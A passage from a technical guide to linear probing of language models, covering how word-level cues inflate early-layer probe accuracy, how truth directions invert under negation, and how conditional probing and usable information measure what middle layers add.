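Accuracy stayed at 1.000 after layer 8, and the shuffled control stayed near chance throughout. The data support a narrower range for where the composed concept forms than the layers 1 to 8 that Leung describes. With 64 test prompts, the sampling error around chance is about 12 points either way, so the scores at layers 1 and 3 could be luck, and the score at layer 2 is borderline. The 0.73 at layer 4 is clearly above chance but still below the 75% that a word-level rule could reach. From layer 5 on, the probe did better than any such rule, by eight prompts at layer 5 and 14 at layer 6, so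 some layer must have combined "not" with the adjective by that depth.

As Leung stresses, the curve doesn't show where the model does this. It shows at which layers one kind of probe, reading an average over all tokens, can separate the classes. The best layer is one point on a gradual rise, and once the score reaches 1.000, the curve can't show further changes. A model may also make the XOR of two features linearly readable without using it. Finding the attention heads responsible would require interventions such as activation patching, which Leung names as the next experiment.

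A more detailed study of negation shows that information can be readable about ten layers before a model uses it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". At the end of the phrase that "not" applies to, a linear classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly by layer 4. They then blocked the last token in Llama-3.1-8B from taking in information from the rest of the prompt, a few layers at a time, and accuracy on the negated prompts dropped sharply when the blocked layers were around layer 14.

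The classifier's label was lexical, since it only had to detect the word "not", while the model's answer required the meaning of the whole phrase. Even then, the models often failed to use what they had computed. They preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, although adding "not" shifted their preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs.

### When the words predict part of the label

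Most real datasets fall between Leung's two datasets. Weighted word counts accounted for most of Bollepally and colleagues' emotion score, and they also account for most of the score with more abstract labels.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained probes to sort exam and course questions by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research with six levels of mental effort, from Remember (recalling a fact) to Create (producing something new). They used 1,128 questions, 188 per level, so chance is 16.7%. They probed the last token at every transformer layer of four models. Accuracy was well above chance from the first layer and reached 90% at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 in two Llama-based models and layer 11 in Gemma 3 4B.

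They suspected that characteristic verbs revealed a question's level, since Remember questions tend to ask students to define or list, and Create questions to design. A classifier using weighted word counts scored 73%, and they attribute the high early-layer scores to such cues. Word counts alone cover about three quarters of the distance from chance to 90%. With 1,128 questions, the remaining 17-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

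It is less clear what those points consist of. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the levels "are not fully formed at the embedding level", but their curve starts at the output of the first transformer layer, and they leave mean pooling for future work. They argue that the errors support a real scale of complexity, because the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels. The probes also confused Apply with Create, which are not neighbours. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute this to the imperative phrasing that both share, which suggests that the probes still used phrasing. The questions came from two collections, one of student queries and one of exam items, so if the mix differed between levels, style would help both the probe and the word counts.

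*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) probes language models for what a user's request would require of an AI system. It labels each request on three yes-or-no questions: whether it needs outside information (Source), whether it needs calculation or comparison (Transformation), and whether it would change something in the world, such as making a booking (World Effect). On 920 ordinary test requests, the Llama-3.1-8B probes got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best text-only classifier. A harder test uses requests whose wording suggests the wrong labels.

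They then had GPT-5 write requests whose wording suggests the wrong label, and kept 220 that a second model had checked. In one request, the user says a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests the system must look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The table gives accuracy on the label each request was designed to disguise.

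| Label | Requests | Word counts (%) | Best text-only classifier (%) | Llama-3.1-8B probe (%) | Gain over word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Transformation | 70 | 44.3 | 55.7 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| World Effect | 73 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 97.3 | 17.8 |

The gains over word counts are 11.7 to 22.9 points. Against the best text-only classifier for each label, they fall to 7.8 points for Source and 11.4 for Transformation, or six and eight requests, which is weak evidence by itself. The gain for World Effect is more convincing, at 13 requests out of 73, although Choo and colleagues define this label by the explicit verbs in the request, so predicting it is partly a matter of word meaning.

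The misleading words also made the probes less accurate. The share of requests for which the probes got all three labels right fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, while the share for word counts fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probes evidently relied on some of the same cues as the word counts, but also used other information.

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on the text that models write while solving maths and science problems. GPT-5 sorted passages into eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, the best classifier on word counts had an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.937 for a probe on the model's vectors. When they tested the probe only on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, it still scored 0.919.

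They also followed identical tokens that occur in two operations. The vectors for the two operations were mixed in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. The mixing at the start is guaranteed because identical tokens have the same embedding, as with a probe on a full stop. The later separation shows that context changed the vectors, but neighbouring words alone could have caused that change, so the passages with misleading vocabulary are stronger evidence.

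Probes sometimes barely outperform a baseline that uses only the words in the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looks for replies that flatter the user or give in to them. On Gemma-3-12B's replies, a baseline using counts of each word had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' advantage was 0.03 to 0.08.

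### Repairing the dataset

A researcher who finds a high start and wants to know what the model computes can work through five steps.

1. List the heaviest words. Train a classifier on word counts with the same split as the probe, then read off the twenty or so largest weights for each class. Words that express the property suggest a matter of meaning, while names, digits or "how to" suggest an artefact. For a mean-pooled probe at layer 0, the product v · e(k) from the earlier derivation gives the same kind of list for the whole vocabulary, including words that the dataset lacks. Single words are not the only cue. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tries word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone, and uses the best of these as its baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*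 (2026) adds counts of capitals, digits and commas, any year mentioned, and whether the text ends in a question mark. The classifier needs as many labelled examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts scored 0.904 on toxicity with about 5,000 labels but 0.836 with 500.

2. Split by vocabulary. Hold out the words that carry the label, so that no test text depends on a word from training. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) does this with an 80/20 split of its vocabulary, trains its probe on words in isolation, and tests it on the held-out words in natural sentences, where the AUROC is 0.91. If the layer-0 score falls to chance, the probe had memorised words. If it stays high, as in Leung's first experiment, similar vectors are carrying the label over to new words, and only a change to the labels or the texts will help. This step can't remove a cue such as "not",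 which has no synonyms to hold out.

3. Build matched pairs, so that every word occurs equally often in both classes. Matching sentence structure isn't enough. If a harmful request about a bomb has a harmless twin about bread, the phrasing no longer predicts the label but the noun does. Crossing two factors removes both cues, as Leung did with polarity and negation and Marks and Tegmark did with cities and countries. A relational label doesn't guarantee this, as the number comparisons in *How High Is 0.6?* showed.

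4. Add a test set with misleading cues. Choo and colleagues wrote new texts for theirs. Jeong and colleagues selected theirs from existing test data, which is cheaper and avoids the style of a generating model. The set should contain both classes, so that a shifted cut-off can't pass for a failure to recognise the property, and a few hundred texts per label if a gain of ten points is to mean anything. A low score on this set has two possible explanations. The model may not represent the property, or the probe may have learned the easy cue because the training data rewarded it. Training a new probe on the matched pairs separates the two.

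5. Rerun the whole curve on the repaired data, from layer 0 and with mean pooling, whichever reading the main probe uses. Layer 0 should now be near chance. If it isn't, a cue has survived or the repair has introduced a new one, and the list from step 1 is the place to look. Length is one such cue if "not" occurs mainly in one class. Leung's design avoids it, because half the phrases in each class contain "not". If the middle layers fall along with layer 0, the original peak came from the words. If they stay high, the model has combined words to make the label readable, although a crossed label with four equal cases needs a score above 75% to show it.

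## High accuracy in the first transformer layers

Some accuracy curves start at chance at layer 0 and come close to their ceiling within a few transformer layers. Poulis and colleagues found this shape in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." is almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. A probe that succeeds this early may be reading something simpler than truth, so chance accuracy at layer 0 is not enough to show that the model computes truth.

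Early layers can raise a probe's score in several ways. Attention can average information from a sentence's words into its last token, feed-forward steps can reprocess single words, and early layers can join the tokens that make up a name.

### Gains from single words and names

Suppose that attention adds nothing in the first layer. The vector after that layer is then

h(1) = e + f(e)

where e is the token's embedding and f is the feed-forward function. Because f depends only on the token, the first layer acts as a second lookup table with a new row for every vocabulary item. But f is not linear, so the new rows can make groups of words separable that a linear probe could not separate before. Suppose that one direction in the embedding table holds the size of a number, and the label marks numbers between 40 and 60. A linear probe on that direction can pick out large numbers or small ones,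 but not a band in the middle. If a feed-forward step computes the distance from 50, one cut-off is enough. A mean-pooled curve would rise from layer 0 to layer 1, although no token has affected any other.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) provides indirect evidence that feed-forward steps in early layers mostly process word identity. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded how feed-forward neurons respond to 407 words with several meanings, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Responses to one word in two senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, were more alike than responses to two synonyms. They divided this difference in similarity by the difference between the same word in the same sense and unrelated words. In GPT-2, the resulting share fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers.

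The high share in the early layers is consistent with a step that mainly reprocesses the token at its own position. It could also be carried over from the embedding table, because the same measure gave 0.71 to 0.88 on raw embeddings. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not merely inherited, but their test requires the feed-forward share to exceed the embedding share, and a feed-forward share of 0.74 does not clearly do so.

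Names are a different case, because tokenisers split rare words and many names into pieces, and the embedding table has no row for the whole. *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which probes 25 models for word forms, reads a split word at its last piece, because earlier work suggests that word-level meaning sits there. Attention first has to bring the earlier pieces to that position. The same applies to names that consist of several ordinary words. New Zealand and Guinea are countries, while Zealand and New Guinea are islands. Give every word a fixed score, and let r be the total for the rest of a fixed sentence:

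- r + new + zealand and r + guinea must be above zero ("country").
- r + zealand and r + new + guinea must be below zero ("island").

Both pairs have the same sum, so, as with Paris and Tokyo, a mean-pooled probe at layer 0 must make at least one mistake. Once an early layer combines "New" with the word after it, a linear probe can classify all four correctly. The curve rises because the model has combined tokens, but only to recognise names.

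A researcher can estimate the effects of per-token processing and name assembly by running each word or name through the first few layers by itself, averaging the resulting vectors over the sentence, and training a probe on that average. Each vector is computed without the rest of the sentence, so any score above this baseline at the same layer has to come from combining words across the sentence.

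### Graded tasks for truth

City statements rule out these word-level explanations, as the Paris and Tokyo example showed. Poulis and colleagues took their city statements from Marks and Tegmark, added harder tasks, and trained one linear probe per layer and task on 70% of the examples. They numbered the factual tasks F0 to F5 and the arithmetic tasks A1 to A3.

| Task | What the statement claims | Examples | In-domain curve |
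|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | A city is in a country | 1,594 | Almost perfect from layer 4 |
| F1 | A city is not in a country | 1,594 | Almost perfect in early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two cities are each in a given country | 1,594 | Almost perfect in early to middle layers |
| F3 | Exactly so many of two cities are in a country | 2,000 | Almost perfect in early to middle layers |
| F4 | Exactly so many of five cities are in a country | 2,000 | Late rise, to an AUROC of about 0.8 |
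| F5 | Counts for two countries among six cities | 2,000 | Late rise |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 | Late rise; about 0.65 at layer 12 |
| A2, A3 | Two and three operations | 1,000 each | Late rise; weaker than A1 |

"In-domain" means that the training and test statements come from the same task. The curves for F0 to F3 look alike, probably because a model can solve F3 by checking two facts without counting. The score dropped when Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, and extending it to five lowered the score only a little more. They centred the vectors but did not rescale them, and used the same penalty at every layer, so it is uncertain exactly which layer a curve reaches its ceiling at. They also acknowledge that harder statements are longer.

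Next, they tested each layer's F0 probe on the other tasks at the same layer. On the negated statements of F1, the probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, the same layers where they were almost perfect on plain statements. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on F1.

An AUROC of 0 requires as much information as an AUROC of 1. The probe must have detected something that goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Whether the city and the country belong together is such a property:

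| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

Marks and Tegmark earlier suggested "close association" as a property that a model might represent before truth. The probability of the text would reverse in much the same way. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes primarily capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement is plain or negated. That wording is imprecise, because all F0 statements are plain and a probe that detected only polarity would score 0.5 on them. The early layers have linked the two names, which takes computation across tokens, but they have not yet applied "not" to the result.

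### The two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues had described the same effect at a single layer with two directions. They approximate the vector of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average vector for that topic and statement type, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The polarity-invariant direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the city data, τ times p is +1 exactly when the city and the country match, so t_P is the matching direction from the table above.

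Both directions were estimated by least squares and tested on held-out topics. The AUROC for t_G was close to 1 on both plain and negated statements. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 on plain statements but close to 0 on negated ones.

The formula also predicts when a probe will invert. In plain statements, the average true vector lies t_G + t_P above the topic average and the average false vector lies the same distance below it. A probe that runs from one class average to the other therefore has the direction w = t_G + t_P. In negated statements, the classes lie t_G − t_P above and below their average. Half the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is

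w · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe ranks the two classes in reverse on negated statements. If t_P and t_G are equally long, the two classes get the same average score. If t_G is longer, the probe also works on negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions accounts for at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares are roughly proportional to the directions' squared lengths. The directions are nearly perpendicular at layer 12, because Bürger and colleagues found that they almost coincide with the first two principal components, which are perpendicular by construction.

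| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Gap on plain statements (sum) | Gap on negated statements (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.10 | About 0.38 | +0.48 | −0.28 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 | +0.66 | 0 |
| 16 | Larger than t_P | Smaller than t_G | Positive | Positive |

The signs match the experiments. The F0 probe inverted at layer 7, and Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 of their closely related model that the direction from plain statements did not separate negated ones. Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-13B show the same order, with plain and negated city statements separating first in opposite directions, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. The calculation is exact only for a probe built from class averages, and logistic regression can weight the two directions differently.

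The in-domain curve does not show this because it depends on the sum of the two shares. A probe for plain statements can be perfect both at layer 7, where t_P provides most of the separation, and at a later layer, where t_G does, so the curve stays flat near 1 while the feature behind it changes. Poulis and colleagues also compared probe directions across layers. For the simpler factual tasks, the directions differed from one another in early layers and were much more alike in late layers, with a sharp transition in the middle layers.

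They suggest that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. This is a fair limit on the finding of two dimensions, since Bürger and colleagues established it at one layer per model. It doesn't undermine Bürger and colleagues' claim that different models go through a stage with both directions, because they found similar pairs in several model families.

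### Drawing and reading a transfer curve

A transfer curve takes the probe from each layer and plots its AUROC on a second dataset, beside the in-domain curve.

1. Choose a second dataset in which the suspected shortcut has the opposite relation to the label. For city statements, this means negation. For "larger than" statements, it means "smaller than".
2. At every layer, train the probe on the first dataset, then test it on held-out examples from that dataset and on the second dataset. Use the same layer for training and testing.
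3. Train a separate probe on the second dataset, to check that the label is readable there at all.
4. Train a third probe on both datasets together, to check whether one direction can serve both.
5. Plot the curves with a line at 0.5. Don't average the transfer scores over several datasets, because scores of 1 and 0 average to 0.5 and look like no signal.

AUROC is better than accuracy for this purpose, because the word "not" can shift all the probe's scores up or down together.

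| In-domain | Transfer | Probe trained on the second dataset | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The two datasets share a direction |
| High | Near 0.5 | High | The probe's direction doesn't serve the second dataset, or two features cancel |
| High | Near 0 | High | The probe depends mostly on a feature that reverses |
| High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The model doesn't represent the label linearly in the second dataset |

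For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between the F0 probe's two curves is almost 1 in layers 4 to 10 and closes in the middle layers. The layer where it closes is a better estimate than layer 4 of where truth becomes readable, although the test could miss other shortcuts. The harder tasks give examples of the second row. At layer 25, the F3 probe scored 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 scored 0.82. The model represents the correct count to some extent, but in a direction that the F3 probe doesn't use.

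Successful transfer is stronger evidence when the datasets differ more. At layer 25, the probe trained on A1 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, each score was at least 0.88, so the probe must have worked on negated statements even though it was trained only on equations, which contain no cities and no "not". By that depth the model apparently has a direction for correctness that covers both equations and cities.

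A general direction may exist even when transfer is low. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on several kinds of honesty data in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind of lie, in which the usual expectation of honesty is inverted, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on simpler kinds of truth, but a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. Step 4 matters because a probe trained on one dataset can use any feature that works there, while training on both datasets rules out features that reverse between them. Marks and Tegmark got better transfer in the same way by adding negated city statements to the training data, and most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words.

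Accuracy can peak at a deeper layer for other sentence forms. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on plain and negated statements and tested them on statements with "and" or "or" and on open-domain facts. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy on these test statements peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on the simple templates. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer, while a polarity-aware probe reached a plateau from layer 21. A layer chosen using simple statements may therefore be too early for complex ones.

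Interpreting a transfer curve also requires an estimate of how far from 0.5 an irrelevant direction's AUROC can be. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested whether a probe for conflicts between a prompt and a model's own knowledge works on a new kind of claim. The probe's AUROC reached 0.94 at its best layer but fell to 0.22 and 0.18 at two others. Both low scores were within the range of scores from 2,000 random directions, and only 2 of the 21 layers had scores above that range, even without correcting for the number of layers tested.

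Random directions can score this far from 0.5 when two sets of texts differ strongly along many directions, as they would if one set had a distinctive style. Poulis and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Still, seven neighbouring layers are unlikely to score near 0 by chance, especially since the calculation with t_G and t_P predicts the reversal.

Transfer curves also depend on the prompt format. When Poulis and colleagues added the instruction asking whether the statement is correct, the probe directions for F0, F1 and F2 became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Probes trained without the instruction lost much of their accuracy on F0 and F1 at some layers. The instruction also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts, raising the A1 probe's average from 0.96 to 1.0. Control prompts of the same length, such as "Read the following sentence.", changed the directions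 less and did not improve transfer.

### Inversion in late layers

Accuracy on negated statements does not necessarily recover in later layers. In an earlier test of negation, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on three late layers of LLaMA-30b. They trained it on true and false statements about six subjects, such as animals and cities, and tested it on scientific facts and on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data and repeated the test on negated facts.

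| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts after more training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated facts were true, so a score of 37% is below chance. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, a classifier that relies more on t_P than on t_G would produce this result. If so, the extra training data should have helped more than it did, since probes trained on both polarities do well elsewhere. The negated statements were a small part of the training data and came from one topic, which may explain some of the shortfall.

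Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested for inversion before and after fine-tuning. He trained probes two thirds of the way through the network on simple geographic statements, then applied them to negated ones. The probes inverted in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, with d′ (the distance between the two classes in standard deviations) of −1.28 and −1.43, or AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, d′ rose to +0.69 and +3.05, or AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98.

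Probes trained directly on negated statements were perfectly accurate in both models before and after fine-tuning. An in-domain accuracy curve would therefore have shown no difference at that depth between a base model whose plain-statement probe inverted and a fine-tuned model whose probe did not.

Laubrock's result supports Bao and colleagues' hypothesis that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It also suggests a reason for the difference between LLaMA-30b, which had no such fine-tuning, and the instruction-tuned models that Poulis and colleagues used. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of city statement aligned in the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B, and Bürger and colleagues also found their two directions in the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

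Laubrock also located the layers that fine-tuning had changed by combining the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other and measuring how well the hybrid answered questions about negated statements. Both hybrids still answered about as well as the fine-tuned models with 8 base layers at the bottom, but the improvement was gone with 16. The layers that matter for negation therefore lie mostly between 9 and 16, which is also where the F0 probe stops inverting in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models and measurements differ, but layers before 9 are probably a poor place to look for truth in a model of this size.

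### Word identity in deeper layers

The argument from a rising curve also assumes that probes in the middle layers no longer rely on words, but words can still be partly recovered from those layers.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that token identity was hardest to recover in roughly the middle half of the network. It then became somewhat easier to recover, but harder again near the end. The study also tested whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of its paraphrase than to that of a sentence that shares its words but not its meaning. Failures were most common at about the depth where token identity was hardest to recover. A low score for token identity therefore doesn't mean that the wording has stopped affecting the vectors.

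The effect varies with the kind of word information. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, accuracy for dictionary forms dropped less in large models, and probes for grammatical endings, such as plural or past tense, stayed at 0.9 to 1.0 in English at all depths. For dictionary forms in the middle layers, probes on the output of the attention step scored 0.2 to 0.4, while probes on the residual stream scored about 0.6 to 0.9. A word's embedding remains in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. Ait Hou and Hwa likewise found that the excess similarity due to word form was smaller in GPT-2's later layers but stayed above zero at every layer of every model they tested.

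These studies measure whether a probe can identify one word among thousands at that word's own position. A lexical shortcut requires much less information, since the probe may only have to detect "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes in the middle layers of multilingual models predict a sentence's polarity perfectly. Accuracy at identifying tokens could therefore fall to half its early-layer value without making this shortcut any less available.

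Testing for the suspected word directly is more informative. At each layer, the researcher trains a second probe to detect that word from the same vector the main probe uses, and plots its accuracy beside the main curve. If the word becomes detectable at the full stop in the same layer where the main curve jumps, the jump may be due to the word. If the main curve keeps rising for several layers after the word is fully detectable, something else must explain the later rise.

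## Measuring what the middle layers add to the words

Subtracting a fair word baseline's score from a middle layer's score estimates what the layer adds, but two things can distort the difference. A deeper layer may add new information while making the words harder for a probe to recover. Conditional probing corrects for this. The baseline may also score close to the best achievable score on the dataset, which leaves little room for a layer to improve on it. A newer method corrects for this by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling.

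### When subtraction gives the wrong answer

Suppose a researcher labels 100 occurrences of words such as "report" and "walk" as nouns or verbs, 50 of each. The word has its usual part of speech in 45 of the nouns and 45 of the verbs. A probe at layer 0 can only learn each word's usual part of speech, so it scores 90%.

Suppose a later layer no longer encodes which word it is and holds only a number c, which is +1 for an unexpected noun, −1 for an unexpected verb and 0 for everything else. A probe on this layer gets the ten exceptions right but has to give the other 90 words the same answer, which is correct for 45 of them. It scores 55%, and subtracting the baseline gives 55 − 90 = −35 points, as if the layer had only lost information.

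A probe that receives both inputs gets all 100 cases right. If s is +1 for words that are usually nouns and −1 for words that are usually verbs, the sign of s + 2c always gives the correct answer. The layer therefore adds ten points to the score from the words alone, the most it could add. Hewitt and colleagues use a hypothetical layer like this one to argue for conditional probing. Real layers are less extreme, but word identity does become harder to decode towards the middle of a network, so subtracting the baseline accuracy tends to understate what the middle layers add.

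Information can become harder to extract from a model's internal vectors without being lost. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different texts to different internal vectors. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts that shared the same vectors, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors. If a layer's vectors determine the text, they contain all the information the text carries about the label. Shannon's information theory ignores how much work it takes to extract that information, so by its measure every layer would carry the same amount of information about the label, and the curve would be flat. A useful measure has to account for what the probe is able to extract.

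### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of permitted classifiers. For this subject, V is normally the set of linear probes. Each classifier f receives a representation r and gives a probability to every possible label. The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any classifier in V can reach:

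H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](y)

Here y is the correct label for each text, and f[r](y) is the probability that f gives to it. The penalty is measured in bits. It is 0 if the classifier is certain and right, 1 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and larger still if it is confident and wrong. H_V(Y), without the R, is the lowest penalty for classifiers that receive no input, which is 1 bit for equal numbers of true and false statements. The V-information is the reduction:

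I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

A probe that is right on 90% of the statements and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, so it extracts 0.53 bits. If it makes the same choices with a probability of 0.99, the penalty rises to 0.68 bits and it extracts only 0.32 bits, although its accuracy is still 90%. V-information therefore depends on how well the probe's confidence matches its accuracy, and a badly chosen weight penalty can distort it.

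If V contains every possible function, the definition becomes Shannon's. With linear predictors and squared error, it becomes a multiple of R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. When V is restricted, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a document does. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the milder example of embeddings, which are easier to learn from than word sequences. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes the label in a strongly non-linear form can have high total information but low usable information.

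### Conditional probing

Let B be the baseline, such as the embedding-layer vector, and h(ℓ) the vector from layer ℓ. Conditional probing takes three steps.

1. Train a probe on B and h(ℓ) joined end to end. If each has 768 numbers, the probe receives 1,536.
2. Train a second probe on B joined to a vector of zeros, or simply on B.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

gain(ℓ) = Perf([B; h(ℓ)]) − Perf([B; 0])

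If the score is the average penalty with its sign reversed, this estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(h(ℓ) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h(ℓ))

The first probe always has access to the words, so the gain doesn't penalize layer ℓ for dropping them. In theory the gain can't be negative, because the probe could set its weights on h(ℓ) to zero. Subtracting the plain difference from the conditional gain leaves H_V(Y | h(ℓ)) − H_V(Y | B, h(ℓ)), which is how much the words would still add to a probe on layer ℓ. The two measures agree when layer ℓ still gives the probe everything useful in the baseline. In the noun and verb example, they differ by 45 points.

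Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, whose layer 0 holds context-free word vectors. The table gives bits of V-information.

| Task | Plain difference, layer 1 | Plain difference, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
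| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When the baseline is subtracted, layer 2 has a fifth less part-of-speech information than layer 1. Conditioning on the words instead halves that gap, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. This partly confirms Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 did better at tagging because word identity is easier to extract from it. The sentiment results barely change, and layer 1's figure is slightly lower after conditioning. That drop is theoretically impossible, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table are within estimation error.

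The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embedding layer. Their published V-entropies give these gains over layer 0, in bits:

| Task | Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | Plain difference | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.175 |
| | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Plain difference | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.722 |
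| | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.784 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | Plain difference | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the plain difference for parts of speech drops by 20% but the conditional gain by only 3%. Most of the apparent decline therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read, while the information the model adds from context stays available to the end. For sentiment, both measures decline after layer 7. The sentiment probe's accuracy is 80.8% on the averaged embeddings and 87.7% at layer 7, so the middle layers add about seven points to what the words give.

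### What to condition on for a whole text

For tagging, the baseline B is the embedding of the word being tagged. A label such as "true" or "harmful" applies to the whole text, and the wrong B can then control for nothing. If the probe reads the last token, B is that token's embedding, and every text ends with a full stop, then B is the same for every text. Conditioning on a constant has no effect, so the "gain" is all the information the layer contains about the label, including what comes from the words themselves.

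For sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues averaged each sentence's word vectors at layer 0 and at the later layers. The layer-0 average can also serve as the baseline B for a last-token probe. The researcher joins the mean-pooled embeddings of the whole text to the last-token vector from layer ℓ, and the gain over B alone measures what that vector adds to the words.

B can come from outside the model. *Data Checklist* describes conditioning on whatever attributes a researcher wants to exclude, which in a probing study could be text length or the presence of "not". A word-count classifier's score is also a good choice, as long as the researcher computes it for each training text with a classifier that was not trained on that text. Otherwise the score will be more reliable on the training texts than on the test texts, and the probe will rely on it too much.

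One weakness of conditional probing is that the conditional gain can include information that the words themselves reveal but a linear probe can't get from B. For example, an early feed-forward step that recodes single words, like the one that separates numbers between 40 and 60 from the rest, counts as a gain even though no token has affected any other. Researchers can exclude such cases by setting B to the per-token baseline from the previous section, which runs each word through the early layers by itself.

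The joined probe also has twice as many weights to estimate. Hewitt and colleagues trained on a large annotated corpus, but with 1,116 statements and 8,192 inputs, the extra dimensions can lower the held-out score and hide a real gain. Researchers can test for this by joining B to the layer-ℓ vector of a different, randomly chosen text. Joining B to a vector of zeros doesn't work, because the probe can't overfit to zeros. If the probe with the random text's vector scores well below the probe on B alone, the extra dimensions are lowering the score, and the researcher needs more data or a stronger penalty.

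### Floor, ceiling and headroom

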